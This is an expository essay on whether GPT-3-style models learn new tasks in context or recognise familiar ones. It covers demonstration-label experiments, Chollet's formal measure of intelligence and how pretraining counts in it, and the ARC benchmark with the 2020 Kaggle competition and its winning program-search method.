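Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether wrong examples ruin a network's performance, as they should if the network learns the task from them. They took 26 standard datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable or whether two sentences mean the same thing, and gave each network 16 examples. They used the correct answers in one condition and picked answers at random from the possible ones in another.

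It lowered accuracy by only 0 to 5 percentage points across nearly all of 12 models (six networks, each with two ways of extracting an answer), and both conditions generally beat having no examples. GPT-3 was among the six networks, though cost limited its tests to six datasets.

Min and colleagues then tested what the examples contributed. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the models they tried. Replacing the possible answers with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points in models that had to produce the answer directly. When the texts and answers were no longer paired, the networks did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. So the examples showed the network what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them, but the network could already get from the texts to the answers. Min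 and colleagues say that if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and answers from the examples, their findings suggest that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time".

For ordinary language tasks, this is the best support for Chollet's remark. Min and colleagues also cite Razeghi and colleagues, who found that networks did better on problems whose terms were more common in the pretraining data, as one would expect if they were drawing on that data.

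The result may not extend to less familiar tasks, because every dataset consisted of natural language and the tasks were of kinds common in web text. A model that can already tell a favourable review from a hostile one might do well despite wrongly labelled examples because it doesn't need them, so the result doesn't show that it couldn't have learned from them. Min and colleagues acknowledge that artificial tasks may depend more on correct answers, as Frieda Rong had observed in 2021. They also report exceptions, including one dataset where random answers lowered performance by nearly 14 points, and note that another group had found a substantial drop when every answer was reversed.

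### Functions the network had not seen

Garg, Tsipras and Liang (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, chose a task where nobody could know the answer beforehand. They used linear functions, which multiply each number in a list by a fixed weight and add up the products. For each prompt, they picked a new function and showed the network some lists with the function's result for each. The network then predicted the result for another list about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method, which chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors on the examples. Separate networks learned to do the same for more complicated functions, including decision trees and small neural networks, and matched or beat methods designed for those functions.

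No stored list of functions could explain this, because there are infinitely many. The experiment also makes the distinction Xie and colleagues seemed to draw between retrieval and learning less clear. One can describe the network as identifying which linear function produced the examples. That would be retrieval if there were five possible functions, but statisticians ordinarily call it learning when there are infinitely many.

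But Garg and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on prompts of this kind. In Chollet's terms, the developers knew what the test would be and prepared the system for it, so success does not show developer-aware generalization. The experiment proves that a network with fixed weights can contain a learning method, but not that training on web text gives GPT-3 one. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later work in which Transformers also handled classes of function absent from pretraining. This partly answers the objection about preparation, but not the one about web text.

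### Reversing the labels

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls the two possibilities task recognition, in which the network identifies a familiar task from the look of the inputs and answers, and task learning, in which it learns a new relation between them. The paper separates the two by replacing the answers with characters that have no clear meaning, assigned at random for each prompt, so the network can rely only on the pairing in the examples.

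*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) used two versions of this idea. The first reversed the labels in the examples, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative". A network that merely recognizes the task will keep giving the usual answers, as the small networks did. Large networks followed the examples and gave the reversed answers, even though they presumably had stronger associations with the usual labels. The second version used unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar" as labels, and the ability to use these also appeared mainly in larger networks.

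Min and colleagues' experiment could not have produced this result. It used random answers, which contain no pattern to learn, so a network could ignore them without doing worse. Reversed answers follow a pattern that contradicts pretraining. The result also fits the original claim that larger networks make better use of examples. It covers several families of models, of which GPT-3's was the earliest, so it supports the claim about scale better than any claim about GPT-3 in particular.

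It is less certain how completely large networks can override what they learned in pretraining. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested the LLaMA and Falcon families over 100 runs per setting and found that they usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones, even when the prompt contained as many examples as the experiment allowed. A learner with no prior expectations would find the two equally easy. People would probably find reversed labels harder too, so the result shows that pretraining influences the networks but doesn't show that they aren't learning.

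Supporters of the inference account could also explain the result. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that Bayesian updating would produce this adaptation to reversed or meaningless labels. That may be so, but if the known tasks include "do the opposite of the usual thing" and "use whatever words the examples use", then recognizing a known task includes much of what most people mean by learning. However, *AutoElicit* (2024) reports evidence from other researchers that language models violate a condition that Bayesian learners must satisfy, roughly that the current prediction should equal the average of the predictions one expects to make after seeing more data. If that evidence holds up, the networks are doing something other than strict inference over known tasks.

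### Where the question stands

Later work mostly treats recognition and learning as abilities that one network can have to different degrees. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) measured both during training and found that the two abilities compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the networks did at in-context learning overall.

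Researchers have also turned their attention to what the training data must be like. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) examines when a network trained on one part of a range of tasks can handle the rest. This does happen, but training on many similar tasks can lead a network to a specialized method that works only for new tasks of the same sort. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, find that data in which rare cases are relatively common make a network better at selecting the right task under unfamiliar conditions, but worse at generalizing, especially from few examples. They still describe the causes of in-context learning as poorly understood. Web text is full of rare cases, so if this trade-off applies to it, a model like GPT-3 would tend to be better at recognizing tasks than at learning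 new ones.

In the most recent statement, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (October 2026), Tong, Zeng and Zhang say that existing theory mainly explains in-context learning as identifying a task from pretraining, and leaves unclear whether it can succeed outside that range. They distinguish two such cases. When only the instruction is unfamiliar, examples can make up for it, because each one adds evidence while the confusion from the instruction stays the same size. When the task itself is unfamiliar, their account relies on breaking it into steps that pretraining did cover. People also build new skills out of old ones, so this dependence on known parts is not obviously a lesser form of learning. For Chollet's argument, it matters how different the whole task can be from anything in the training data, and who works out the steps.

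None of this later research aimed to determine what happened inside GPT-3 in 2020. The older experiments suggest that it mostly recognized ordinary language tasks, though the word puzzles suggest it sometimes did more than recognize a task.

### What each answer concedes

If GPT-3 only recognized tasks, its defenders would have to give up the claim that it was acquiring skills. Its few-shot scores would measure how much it had learned in pretraining, and Chollet's description of skill gained from large amounts of data would apply to it. Its defenders could still say, as Brown and colleagues did, that organizing so many tasks and identifying the right one from a few examples was an advance for language models. Chollet said something similar when he called GPT-3 a useful associative memory.

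Suppose instead that pretraining gave GPT-3 methods for learning within certain families of tasks, as training on linear functions did for Garg and colleagues' networks. Then the sceptic is right that its data limited its abilities, and its failure to reverse words is the sort of limit one would expect. But the comparison with a lookup table fails, because a table has no method for handling functions it hasn't stored. The sceptic would also have to accept that predicting text can produce a learner of some kind, and the disagreement would then be about how wide the families are and whether they widen with scale.

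Even if GPT-3 learned a few tasks entirely from scratch, an important part of the sceptic's case still holds. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, and after a hundred examples GPT-3 still solved only 15% of the harder anagrams. Its defenders could justifiably say that it acquired skills, which Chollet doubted in 2020. To claim that it acquired them efficiently, they would also have to say how much of its 300 billion tokens of training should count as experience used to learn them.

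## How the formal definition counts pretraining

Whether GPT-3 acquired its skills efficiently depends on what its 300 billion tokens of training count as, and Chollet's one-sentence definition of intelligence does not settle this. He also gave the definition as a formula, with separate numbers for priors, experience and generalization difficulty. The formula makes it easier to see an assumption in the critique of GPT-3.

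### Tasks, systems and skill programs

The formula describes a learner, which Chollet calls the intelligent system, facing a task. The task presents situations, and each response to a situation earns a score and some feedback. The system responds through a program it produces, called the skill program. During a training phase, the system uses the feedback to update itself and produce better skill programs. In the evaluation phase that follows, the last skill program runs on its own, and its score is the skill.

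In chess, the system would be whatever learns the game, and the skill program would be the finished player.

Chollet defines a curriculum as the full sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training. The same system may learn a task well from one curriculum and badly from another, so the formula includes a probability for each possible curriculum.

### Priors, experience and difficulty in bits

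Chollet measures how much a system knew in advance using algorithmic complexity, a concept from algorithmic information theory. The algorithmic complexity of a string *s*, written H(*s*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses usually has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list can reproduce it.

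H(*s* | *t*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *s* when it can also read another string, *t*. If *t* contains a copy of *s*, this length is close to zero. If the two strings are unrelated, it equals H(*s*). The difference between H(*s*) and H(*s* | *t*) is the amount of information that *t* holds about *s*.

Programs are strings too, so the same method can measure how much of a solution a system already holds. Let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches the required level of skill in evaluation, and let S₀ be the system before it starts training on the task. Then the system's priors are:

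```
P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | S₀)] / H(Sol)
```

The priors term is the fraction of the solution that the system contained at the start. It ranges from 0 for none of the solution to 1 for all of it.

Experience is a sum over the steps of training, where Sₜ is the system at step *t* and dataₜ is what it receives there:

```
E = (1 / H(Sol)) × Σₜ [H(Sol | Sₜ) − H(Sol | Sₜ, dataₜ)]
```

Each term is the amount by which the new data would shorten a description of the solution, given what the system holds at that moment. Data add nothing if they are irrelevant or repeat information the system already holds. But useful information that the system fails to retain counts again if it appears in later data.

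For generalization difficulty, imagine a video game in which every training level has its exit on the right. The simplest program that does perfectly in training just walks right. If the exits in the evaluation levels are on the right too, that program is already the solution and the task requires no generalization. If they could be anywhere, the solution needs a way of searching for exits, which the training-time program lacks. Let TrainSol be the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the training situations. Then:

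```
GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, S₀) / H(Sol)
```

This is the fraction of the solution that is still missing given both the simplest training-time program and the initial system, S₀. Including S₀ makes the measure developer-aware, because anything the developers foresaw and built in is part of S₀, so the system gets no credit for it.

### The whole measure

Chollet puts the three quantities together like this:

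```
intelligence = average over tasks of  ω × θ × Σ_C p(C) × GD / (P + E)
```

Here θ is the required level of skill at a task, ω is the value someone places on having that skill, and *p*(C) is the probability of curriculum C. The denominator is all the relevant information the system had, from the start or from training. A system scores well if it had little relevant information but still reached the required skill on a task that needed a lot of generalization.

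The sum includes only the curricula after which the system reaches the required skill. A system that reaches that skill half the time loses about half its score, and one that never reaches it scores zero on that task, whatever its priors. Chollet leaves computation, time and energy out of the formula, though he says a measure could include them, so the amounts used to train GPT-3 don't affect its score.

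In a hypothetical example, two systems, A and B, learn the same task and end up equally skilled. Each has only one possible curriculum, and value times skill is 1, so the score is GD / (P + E). System B's developers pretrained it on material similar to the task.

| System | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 |
| B, pretrained on similar material | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053 |

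A's score is 19 times as high as B's, even though B needed only a sixth of A's experience and anyone watching them practise would call B the faster learner. Most of the gap comes from the numerator, since B would have scored about 0.53 with a GD of 0.5.

But B could not have had a GD of 0.5. It started with nine tenths of the solution, so at most one tenth was left to generalize to. In general, GD cannot exceed 1 − P, because having TrainSol as well as S₀ never makes the shortest description of the solution longer. A system with priors of 0.9 therefore cannot score above 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, on a task where value times skill is 1. High priors lower the score both by raising the denominator and by limiting the numerator.

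### Where GPT-3's pretraining belongs

The critics claim that GPT-3 resembles system B. Checking this requires deciding where GPT-3's pretraining fits in Chollet's formal definition, and he doesn't specify that. He treats tasks one at a time and has the system start each in a "blank" state, with nothing carried over from other tasks. GPT-3 starts every task already trained on another, much larger one, predicting web text.

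One could treat the finished network as the system and the examples in the prompt as its training phase. Pretraining is then part of S₀ and counts as priors. This fits Chollet's August 2020 interview, in which he said that for someone learning Go, a background in other board games would be part of their priors. One could also treat the untrained network and OpenAI's training procedure together as the system, in which case GPT-3 had almost no priors and a great deal of experience.

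One could also, more harshly, treat GPT-3 as a skill program because its weights no longer change. It would then have no intelligence to measure, and any credit would belong to the process that trained it. Chollet came close to this view when he told Patel in 2024 that a language model is frozen while people prompt it and so learns nothing on the fly. But this assumes that in-context learning isn't learning, when a network can hold what it has picked up from the prompt in its activations (the values it computes as it reads) without changing any weights.

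The choice between priors and experience matters less than it seems to. Suppose that S₀ is the untrained network and Sₖ is the same network after pretraining. The training program computes each state from the previous state and the new data, so those two together hold at least as much information about the solution as the next state does. Setting aside small constants, this gives:

```
H(Sol | Sₜ) − H(Sol | Sₜ, dataₜ)  ≥  H(Sol | Sₜ) − H(Sol | Sₜ₊₁)
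```

The left side is what counts as experience at that step, and the right side is what the network gained from it. When we add up the steps, the intermediate states on the right cancel:

```
E from pretraining  ≥  [H(Sol | S₀) − H(Sol | Sₖ)] / H(Sol)
```

The right side now equals the amount we subtract from P when we take the untrained network as the starting point. So moving pretraining from priors to experience adds at least as much to E as it removes from P, and the denominator stays the same or gets larger. It stays the same only if the network retained everything relevant in its training data. GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia more than three times, and a useful passage that the network didn't retain the first time counts toward E again the next time.

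The effect on the numerator is harder to work out, because TrainSol would now have to predict web text as well. But a program that predicted the text perfectly would contain anything in the text relevant to the task, so there is no reason to expect a higher generalization difficulty. Classifying pretraining as experience instead of priors therefore does not help GPT-3's defenders, who would have to show either that pretraining should not count at all or that it supplied little of the solution.

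### Why the size of the corpus is not a penalty

Chollet's formula does not include the total amount of training data, which for GPT-3 was 300 billion tokens. P is a fraction of the solution, so it cannot exceed 1 however much data a system was trained on, and E includes only data that would help with the task. If OpenAI had added a trillion tokens about medieval tax law, neither number would change for an unrelated task. Under Chollet's definition, then, training on far more text than any person could read does not count against GPT-3.

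The critique therefore must also assume that the corpus contained examples of the skills on which people tested GPT-3. This is clearly true for translation, so GPT-3 deserves little credit for that skill on this measure. The assumption is unnecessary for tasks that GPT-3 could not do, because failing to reach the required skill already gives a score of zero. For example, GPT-3 never learned to reverse words, so it scores zero on that task even if its corpus contained no reversed words.

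A sceptic can use these points to argue that GPT-3 had already seen the solution to everything it could do. Intermediate cases are harder to judge, such as removing symbols inserted into a word, where examples in the prompt raised its accuracy from 8% to 67%. If hardly any web pages contain that puzzle, GPT-3 should get some credit for solving it. How much depends partly on θ, the required skill level, because 67% is enough if θ is 60% but earns no credit if θ is 90%.

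The formula also gives odd results for tasks that need a lot of knowledge. A program that unscrambles anagrams needs a list of words, which makes up nearly all of the program's length. As a rough guess, the list takes 100,000 bits and the unscrambling rule takes 500. Anyone who knows English, human or machine, then starts with priors of about 0.995, even if the rule is new to them. A person who grasps the rule from one example adds about 0.005 of experience. A network that needs 100 examples, each of which contains the whole rule, adds at most about 0.5. If the generalization difficulty is the same for both, the person's score is at most about 1.5 times the network's, although the network needed 100 times as many examples.

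When most people compare how efficiently humans and GPT-3 learn, they are thinking of how many examples each needs. To show the difference, the tasks should need very little background knowledge, so that the new rule makes up most of the solution.

### Pretraining and evolution

People who defend language models often reply that human learners had a kind of pretraining too. GPT-3's weights began as random numbers, whereas a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. On this view, pretraining should be compared to evolution, perhaps with childhood included, and a network reading a prompt should be compared to a person learning a new task. Patel put versions of this argument to Chollet in 2024, saying that our ancestors had billions of years to learn to recognize spatial patterns, and that people then go through years of schooling and drill before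 they can do mathematics.

Anything a newborn inherits from evolution that bears on a task is in S₀, so the formula counts it as priors. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), which restates the measure as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and structural priors required, makes the same point about the skills that natural selection builds into animals. A spider's inherited ability to build a web, for example, does not make it more intelligent by this measure. So even if pretraining is compared to evolution, it still counts for GPT-3, and the question becomes how much to count for what humans inherit.

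Chollet told Patel that people are born knowing extremely little about the world but able to learn about it very efficiently. He said that many insects rely on behaviour written into their genes, and that evolution would have given humans fixed behaviour too if our environment had been as predictable. A footnote to his 2019 paper describes evolution as "extremely low-bandwidth", meaning that natural selection can pass very little information from the environment into the genes. In the 2020 interview he said that most of what people do on an ordinary day is nothing like what their ancestors did a million years ago.

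A comparison of total size supports him. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than 450 times as much. But for genes, as for the corpus, what matters is how much of a particular solution they contain, not their total size. 750 megabytes is ample room for ideas such as object, number and symmetry, which might be most of what a simple visual puzzle requires. The point about ancestors is therefore stronger, since no genome can contain the rules of chess because nobody's ancestors had to play it to survive.

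The comparison also has to use the same rule for people and GPT-3. Counting evolution as priors includes only what survived in the genes and leaves out most of what happened to our ancestors. Counting pretraining as experience also includes relevant text that GPT-3 was trained on but did not retain. Treating evolution as priors and pretraining as experience therefore makes the gap between people and GPT-3 look larger than it is. Pretraining should count as priors too, measured by what the trained network contains.

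The harder problem for Chollet is that he says people are born with an ability to learn. He does not count inborn learning strategies against people, so in fairness GPT-3 should get the same treatment for any it got from pretraining. Patel argued that pretraining does supply such strategies. His example was Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers when given a dictionary and grammar book in its prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a suitable template from its training data.

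Neither Patel nor Chollet could show what had happened inside the model. A grammar book in the prompt also counts as experience, and a lot of it, so the example is less clearly a case of efficient learning than Patel suggested. But Chollet conceded in the same conversation that larger models need fewer examples to pick up new patterns in training, because they have more reusable building blocks. He still maintained that scaling up a model does not increase its intelligence "one bit".

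The formula is consistent with both statements only because it does not separate knowledge from strategy. A tendency to try symmetrical patterns first, for example, is a learning strategy, but it is also information about solutions, because it shortens the description of any solution that involves symmetry. The formula therefore counts it as priors, whether it came from evolution, school or web text. A strategy is left out of the priors only if it helps the system learn without shortening the description of the solution, for instance by helping it remember what it reads. The formula therefore counts more learning strategies as priors than Chollet's prose does, and people who rely on the prose cannot use the formula to show that pretraining gave GPT-3 only knowledge. The experiments on in-context learning are better evidence on that question.

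### Objections to the measure

Nobody has calculated this measure for GPT-3, and nobody could do so exactly, because no program can compute H(*s*) for every string. The length of any known solution to a task is an upper bound on H, but in general there is no way to rule out a shorter solution. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of H. He also complains that Chollet proves no theorems with this formalism.

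Gurevich's most specific objection concerns the programming language, which affects the length of the shortest program. Theorists usually tolerate this because switching languages changes H by no more than a constant. But the constant can be very large, and generalization difficulty (GD) is a ratio. Suppose the missing part of a solution takes 1 bit and the whole solution takes 100. GD is then 0.01, which means the task needs almost no generalization. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the lengths become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and GD for the same task is almost 1, the maximum.

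Nobody would choose that language, and Gurevich accepts that one could in principle specify a sensible language with little built in. The objection still has some force for simple puzzles, because their solutions are so short that even a modest constant would change the scores noticeably.

Whoever applies the formula must also choose which tasks are in scope, what each is worth, what level of skill is enough and how likely each curriculum is. If the scope were tasks that people often write about, GPT-3 would reach the required skill on many of them, but with high priors. If the scope were unfamiliar puzzles, it would mostly score zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) similarly argues that most definitions of AGI leave choices such as which tasks count unstated, and that those choices largely determine whether a system qualifies. *On the universal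 definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that the approach is centred on humans. Chollet accepts this, since he wants to measure humanlike intelligence and doubts that any other kind is worth benchmarking yet.

The same paper also argues that measuring learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning. The formula doesn't, because it adds up the relevant information a system needed to reach the required skill level, θ, however unevenly it learned. But uneven learning does make the choice of θ important. A low θ favours a system that learns the basics quickly and then stalls over one that starts slowly but goes further, and a high θ reverses this.

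A blogger's *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) objects that priors are a mathematical convenience and don't describe how human minds work. But P, the definition's term for priors, covers any information in a mind that would shorten the solution, whether or not it is labelled as a prior. In practice, nobody can read that information out of a human brain, so any comparison with humans relies on a guess about their priors.

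Gurevich also discussed the definition with Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2010. Valiant agreed that Chollet had a model but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to, because the ordinary idea of intelligence is too broad for any model to capture well.

Chollet offers the formula as a "North Star" for research and does not claim to have found the "one true" definition. Gurevich thinks this is the right way to treat it, and says that the information theory serves as inspiration and that little in Chollet's approach depends on it. If the formula is only a guide, it matters little that it cannot be computed. Researchers can still use it to ask what a system knew beforehand, what it received in training and how far the test departs from both.

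But the defence also means that critics cannot present a low score for GPT-3 as a mathematical result, since nobody has calculated one.

Chollet concedes that fully quantifying a system's priors is impractical, even for a single task. Instead, he recommends that a test state which priors it assumes, and that people and machines both start with only those priors. He designed ARC to follow this advice as closely as he could.

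## What ARC and the 2020 Kaggle competition tested

Chollet tried to make ARC a test that nobody could pass by practising, but he wrote that it might be open to shortcuts, meaning ways to solve the puzzles without anything like intelligence. He added that a public competition should reveal any shortcuts quickly. The 2020 Kaggle competition therefore tested both ARC and the programs people entered.

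### The puzzles

Chollet's puzzles, which he calls tasks, are divided into 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept private. Tasks have 3.3 demonstrations on average, each pairing an input grid with the correct output grid. A new input grid, or occasionally two or three, follows the demonstrations. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, with a median height of 9 cells and a median width of 10. Each cell has one of ten colours, which the data files store as the digits 0 to 9.

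The solver has to build the whole output grid, including its height and width, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. It gets three tries at each test grid, and the only feedback is whether each try was right. The score is the share of tasks solved. A grid of 90 cells in ten colours can be filled in 10^90 ways, so even a score of a few per cent cannot come from random guessing.

*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (Ferré, 2021) illustrates the format with a training task. The puzzle below follows the same rule on smaller, made-up grids, with 0 for the black background.

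```
Demonstration 1               Demonstration 2

0 0 0 0 0 0     4 4 4 4       0 0 0 0 0     1 1 1
0 2 2 2 2 0     4 2 2 4       0 0 3 3 3     1 3 1
0 2 4 4 2 0  →  4 2 2 4       0 0 3 1 3  →  1 1 1
0 2 4 4 2 0     4 4 4 4       0 0 3 3 3
0 2 2 2 2 0                   0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0

Test input

0 0 0 0 0 0
6 6 6 6 0 0
6 6 6 6 0 0     →  ?
6 6 5 6 0 0
6 6 6 6 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
```

Most people will see a small square lying on a larger one. The rule is to cut out the larger square and swap the two colours, which gives this answer:

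```
5 5 5 5
5 5 5 5
5 5 6 5
5 5 5 5
```

The colours change from grid to grid, so a rule such as "turn every 2 into a 4" won't work. A more plausible rule is to draw a frame one cell thick in the inner colour and fill the rest with the outer colour. That reproduces both demonstrations, but on the test grid it puts a block of four 6s in the middle, where there should be a single 6 lower down. More than one rule can fit the demonstrations, so the solver has to pick the one that also works on the test grid. Chollet did not expect the simplest fitting rule to be right every time, which is one reason he allowed three tries.

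Most of ARC's tasks are handmade, because if one program had generated them all, a developer could work out how it operated and solve every task at once. Chollet also thought that hundreds of different tasks would make it impractical to write a separate solution for each. Developers never see the private tasks, so they can't write solutions for those at all. ARC uses these measures to test developer-aware generalization.

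### What a solver is supposed to know

Chollet's list of the priors that ARC assumes comes from research on Core Knowledge, the basic notions that developmental psychologists hold to be innate in humans. It has four parts:

- Objects. Cells that touch or share a colour form an object, which is still the same object when noise or another shape covers part of it. Objects can also affect each other by contact, as when a shape slides until it hits something.
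- Goals. Some tasks are easiest to understand as an agent trying to get somewhere, such as a line that turns at each obstacle. Chollet thought this notion useful but perhaps not strictly necessary.
- Numbers. Tasks may involve counting, comparing, sorting by size, and simple addition and subtraction, with quantities below about ten.
- Geometry. This covers lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and the difference between inside and outside.

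ARC contains no language, pictures of real objects or facts about the world, so neither training on the whole web nor a good education should help much. Each task also needs so little background knowledge that its new rule can make up a large part of the solution, which a comparison of learning efficiency requires.

Chollet admitted that the list might be wrong. Nobody knows exactly which notions are innate, so he could not be sure that ARC captured them. In their 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues describe the priors more loosely, as things children acquire very early, typically before age four. An adult who takes the test has also had decades of practice with diagrams, tables and puzzles. Chollet didn't expect practice on the training tasks to improve people's scores, but said someone would have to test this. Whether a lifetime of similar material improves their scores is a separate question,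 similar to the one about GPT-3's pretraining.

### How well people do

In 2019 Chollet reported that three people with high IQs had tried the tasks without communicating, and that every task had been solved by at least one of them. Chollet and colleagues later reported that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original private evaluation tasks and together solved all of them. These results show that people can solve the tasks, but they are weak evidence of how the average person would do, because two or three people chosen for their intelligence don't represent the general population. Chollet wrote that he hoped to collect enough human data for a statistical study.

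In a larger 2024 study at New York University, LeGris, Vong and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. According to Chollet and colleagues, ten workers attempted each of the 400 public evaluation tasks, and at least one worker solved the task in 99% of cases.

The 99% figure is the share of tasks that at least one of ten workers would solve, so it is a poor measure of how well each worker did. If each worker had a 37% chance of solving any given task, the chance that all ten would fail would be 0.63^10, or about 1%. The group could therefore reach 99% even if each worker failed most of the tasks. People who compare a program's score with the claim that humans can solve all of ARC are comparing one program with the best results of a group. Even a 37% success rate would be higher than the score of every program in the 2020 competition, though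 those programs were tested on a different set of tasks.

It matters which set a solver is tested on, because nobody had matched the sets for difficulty. The training tasks are easier than the rest. Ferré's solver, which looks for the shortest description of the grids, solved 29 of the 400 training tasks but 6 of the 400 public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize (2024) reported evidence that the private tasks are slightly harder than the public evaluation tasks, and that some ARC tasks are easy for AI but hard for people, the opposite of what Chollet intended.

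### The competition

The contest lasted three months. Entrants could use the public tasks to develop their programs. They submitted code, and Kaggle ran it under a time limit on 100 of the private tasks, allowing three attempts at each test grid. The entrants never saw those 100 tasks.

A competitor using the name icecuber won. Reports of his score vary slightly. Chollet and colleagues give 20% in their text and 20.6% in a chart, without explaining the difference. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, an entrant's account, gives 21 tasks out of 100. All three figures could be right if Kaggle scored test grids instead of tasks, since some tasks have more than one test grid. If the 100 tasks had 102 grids, 21 correct grids would make 20.6%, and they could have come from either 20 or 21 tasks. This is a guess, but the difference doesn't affect the dispute.

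The second- and third-placed teams finished close behind the winner. *Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)*, a community list of solvers and their results, credits them with 19 tasks each, and two more Kaggle entries with 14 and 8. Ferré mentions a competitor who tried to evolve programs from a small grammar of grid operations and solved 3%. The entrant who wrote the Weights & Biases account solved 20 training tasks but only one hidden task.

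Chollet and colleagues, who designed the test, say that no entry based on deep learning scored above 1%, but they don't say how many such entries there were or how good they were. Some entrants tried neural networks, including vision models. The entrant who wrote for Weights & Biases trained one to recognize concepts such as symmetry and counting, hoping to use it to narrow a search. The network seemed to work fairly well, but the entrant dropped out midway, early in the pandemic, without testing the idea further.

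The contest also steered people away from deep learning. Chollet had advised entrants to write a domain-specific language, a small set of operations for one kind of problem, and search for programs in it. The time limit rewarded fast, hand-optimized code. According to Weights & Biases, nearly everyone ended up with much the same operations: cutting out parts of a grid, recolouring, moving or copying them, and checking for symmetry. So the 1% reflects what a few people managed with neural networks in three months, while most of the effort went into other methods.

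### How the winning program worked

Icecuber's program searched through chains of 142 hand-coded operations for one that would turn each demonstration's input into its output. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) gives examples of these operations. One separated a grid into its background and its objects, treating connected cells of the same colour as an object. Others rotated or reflected a grid, and another picked out the object with the most non-black cells.

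*Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) describes the search itself:

1. The program applied its operations to the input grids, then applied more operations to the results. It stored every intermediate grid, called a piece, in a graph that recorded how it had been made.
2. It looked for a piece that matched the required output in the demonstrations.
3. If no single piece matched, it stacked several pieces on top of each other, adding whichever brought the result closest to the demonstrated outputs, cell by cell.

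The program could then apply the same chain to the test grid. If its library had one operation that cut out the largest object and another that swapped two colours, it would solve the puzzle with the two squares in two steps.

The search is difficult because the number of possible chains grows quickly with their length. With 142 operations, there are 20,164 chains of two steps, about 2.9 million of three and more than 400 million of four. *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022) compares the winner with a newer solver called ARGA. On tasks that involve moving objects, the winning program added an average of 2.2 million nodes to its search before it found a correct solution. ARGA described each grid as a set of related objects and used the demonstrations to rule out operations. It needed about a thousandth as many nodes, though it usually solved slightly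 fewer tasks.

The same comparison shows that the winning entry often chose rules like the one-cell frame. On 31 movement tasks, it found programs that reproduced the demonstrations for 21, but only 15 of those programs gave the right answer on the test grid. A long enough search will find chains that fit two or three examples by accident.

Icecuber solved 200 ARC tasks by hand and then wrote his operations, so a person had worked out what ARC puzzles tend to require before the program started searching. The second-placed team also wrote its 50 operations by hand, and it used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising chains.

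The programmers got better at ARC as they worked on more of its tasks, but their programs did not. The winning program did acquire some skills, however. Given two or three demonstrations of a task that neither it nor icecuber had seen, it sometimes produced a small program that performed the task. In Chollet's terms, that makes it an intelligent system producing skill programs, at least for tasks within reach of its operations. It also resembles the solver he had sketched in 2019, which would express Core Knowledge as operations, generate candidate programs, and submit the best three. Chollet thought that building the right set of operations was critical to progress in general AI. He envisioned a more abstract set than the winning program's, along with a system that reused parts of its earlier solutions and could learn which programs were likely to be right.

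Icecuber himself wrote, in a remark that Ferré quotes, "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI."

### What the low score shows

Chollet had predicted that existing methods could not easily solve ARC, and the winner of the 2020 Kaggle competition scored only 20%. On its history page, ARC Prize calls this score "the first strong evidence" that his ideas were pointing in the right direction. According to Weights & Biases, the organizers had been confident that nobody would solve even 20 of the 100 tasks, so the winner did slightly better than they expected, but not by enough to undermine Chollet's prediction.

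A correct prediction is strong evidence for a view only if its opponents would have predicted something else. Believers in deep learning seem to have had little reason to expect a high score in 2020. The public training set had only about 1,300 demonstration pairs, and neural networks of that period usually needed far more data to learn anything from scratch. Their failure confirms Chollet's complaint that they were data-hungry, which few people disputed. A believer in scaling would have said that a network first needs broad pretraining, and the contest ended before anyone could enter GPT-3.

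The winner's method also creates a problem for ARC. Icecuber scored 20% by writing human knowledge into a program, which Chollet had warned against. The best score rose to only 33% over the next four years, and Chollet and colleagues credit the gain mainly to better handwritten sets of operations. They attribute the slow pace to a lack of progress towards AGI. But if better handwritten operations were enough to raise the score, the scores in those years reflected programmers' work at least as much as any machine's ability to learn.

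ARC Prize accepts part of this, saying that brute-force search demonstrates skill and "is not a demonstration of intelligence". In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, Mitchell asks how much brute-force computation a method can use before it violates the spirit of ARC. She thinks the aim is to solve the puzzles by a method that leads to progress in AI more generally. This is a reasonable aim for a prize, but judging whether a system has met it requires examining how the system works as well as its score.

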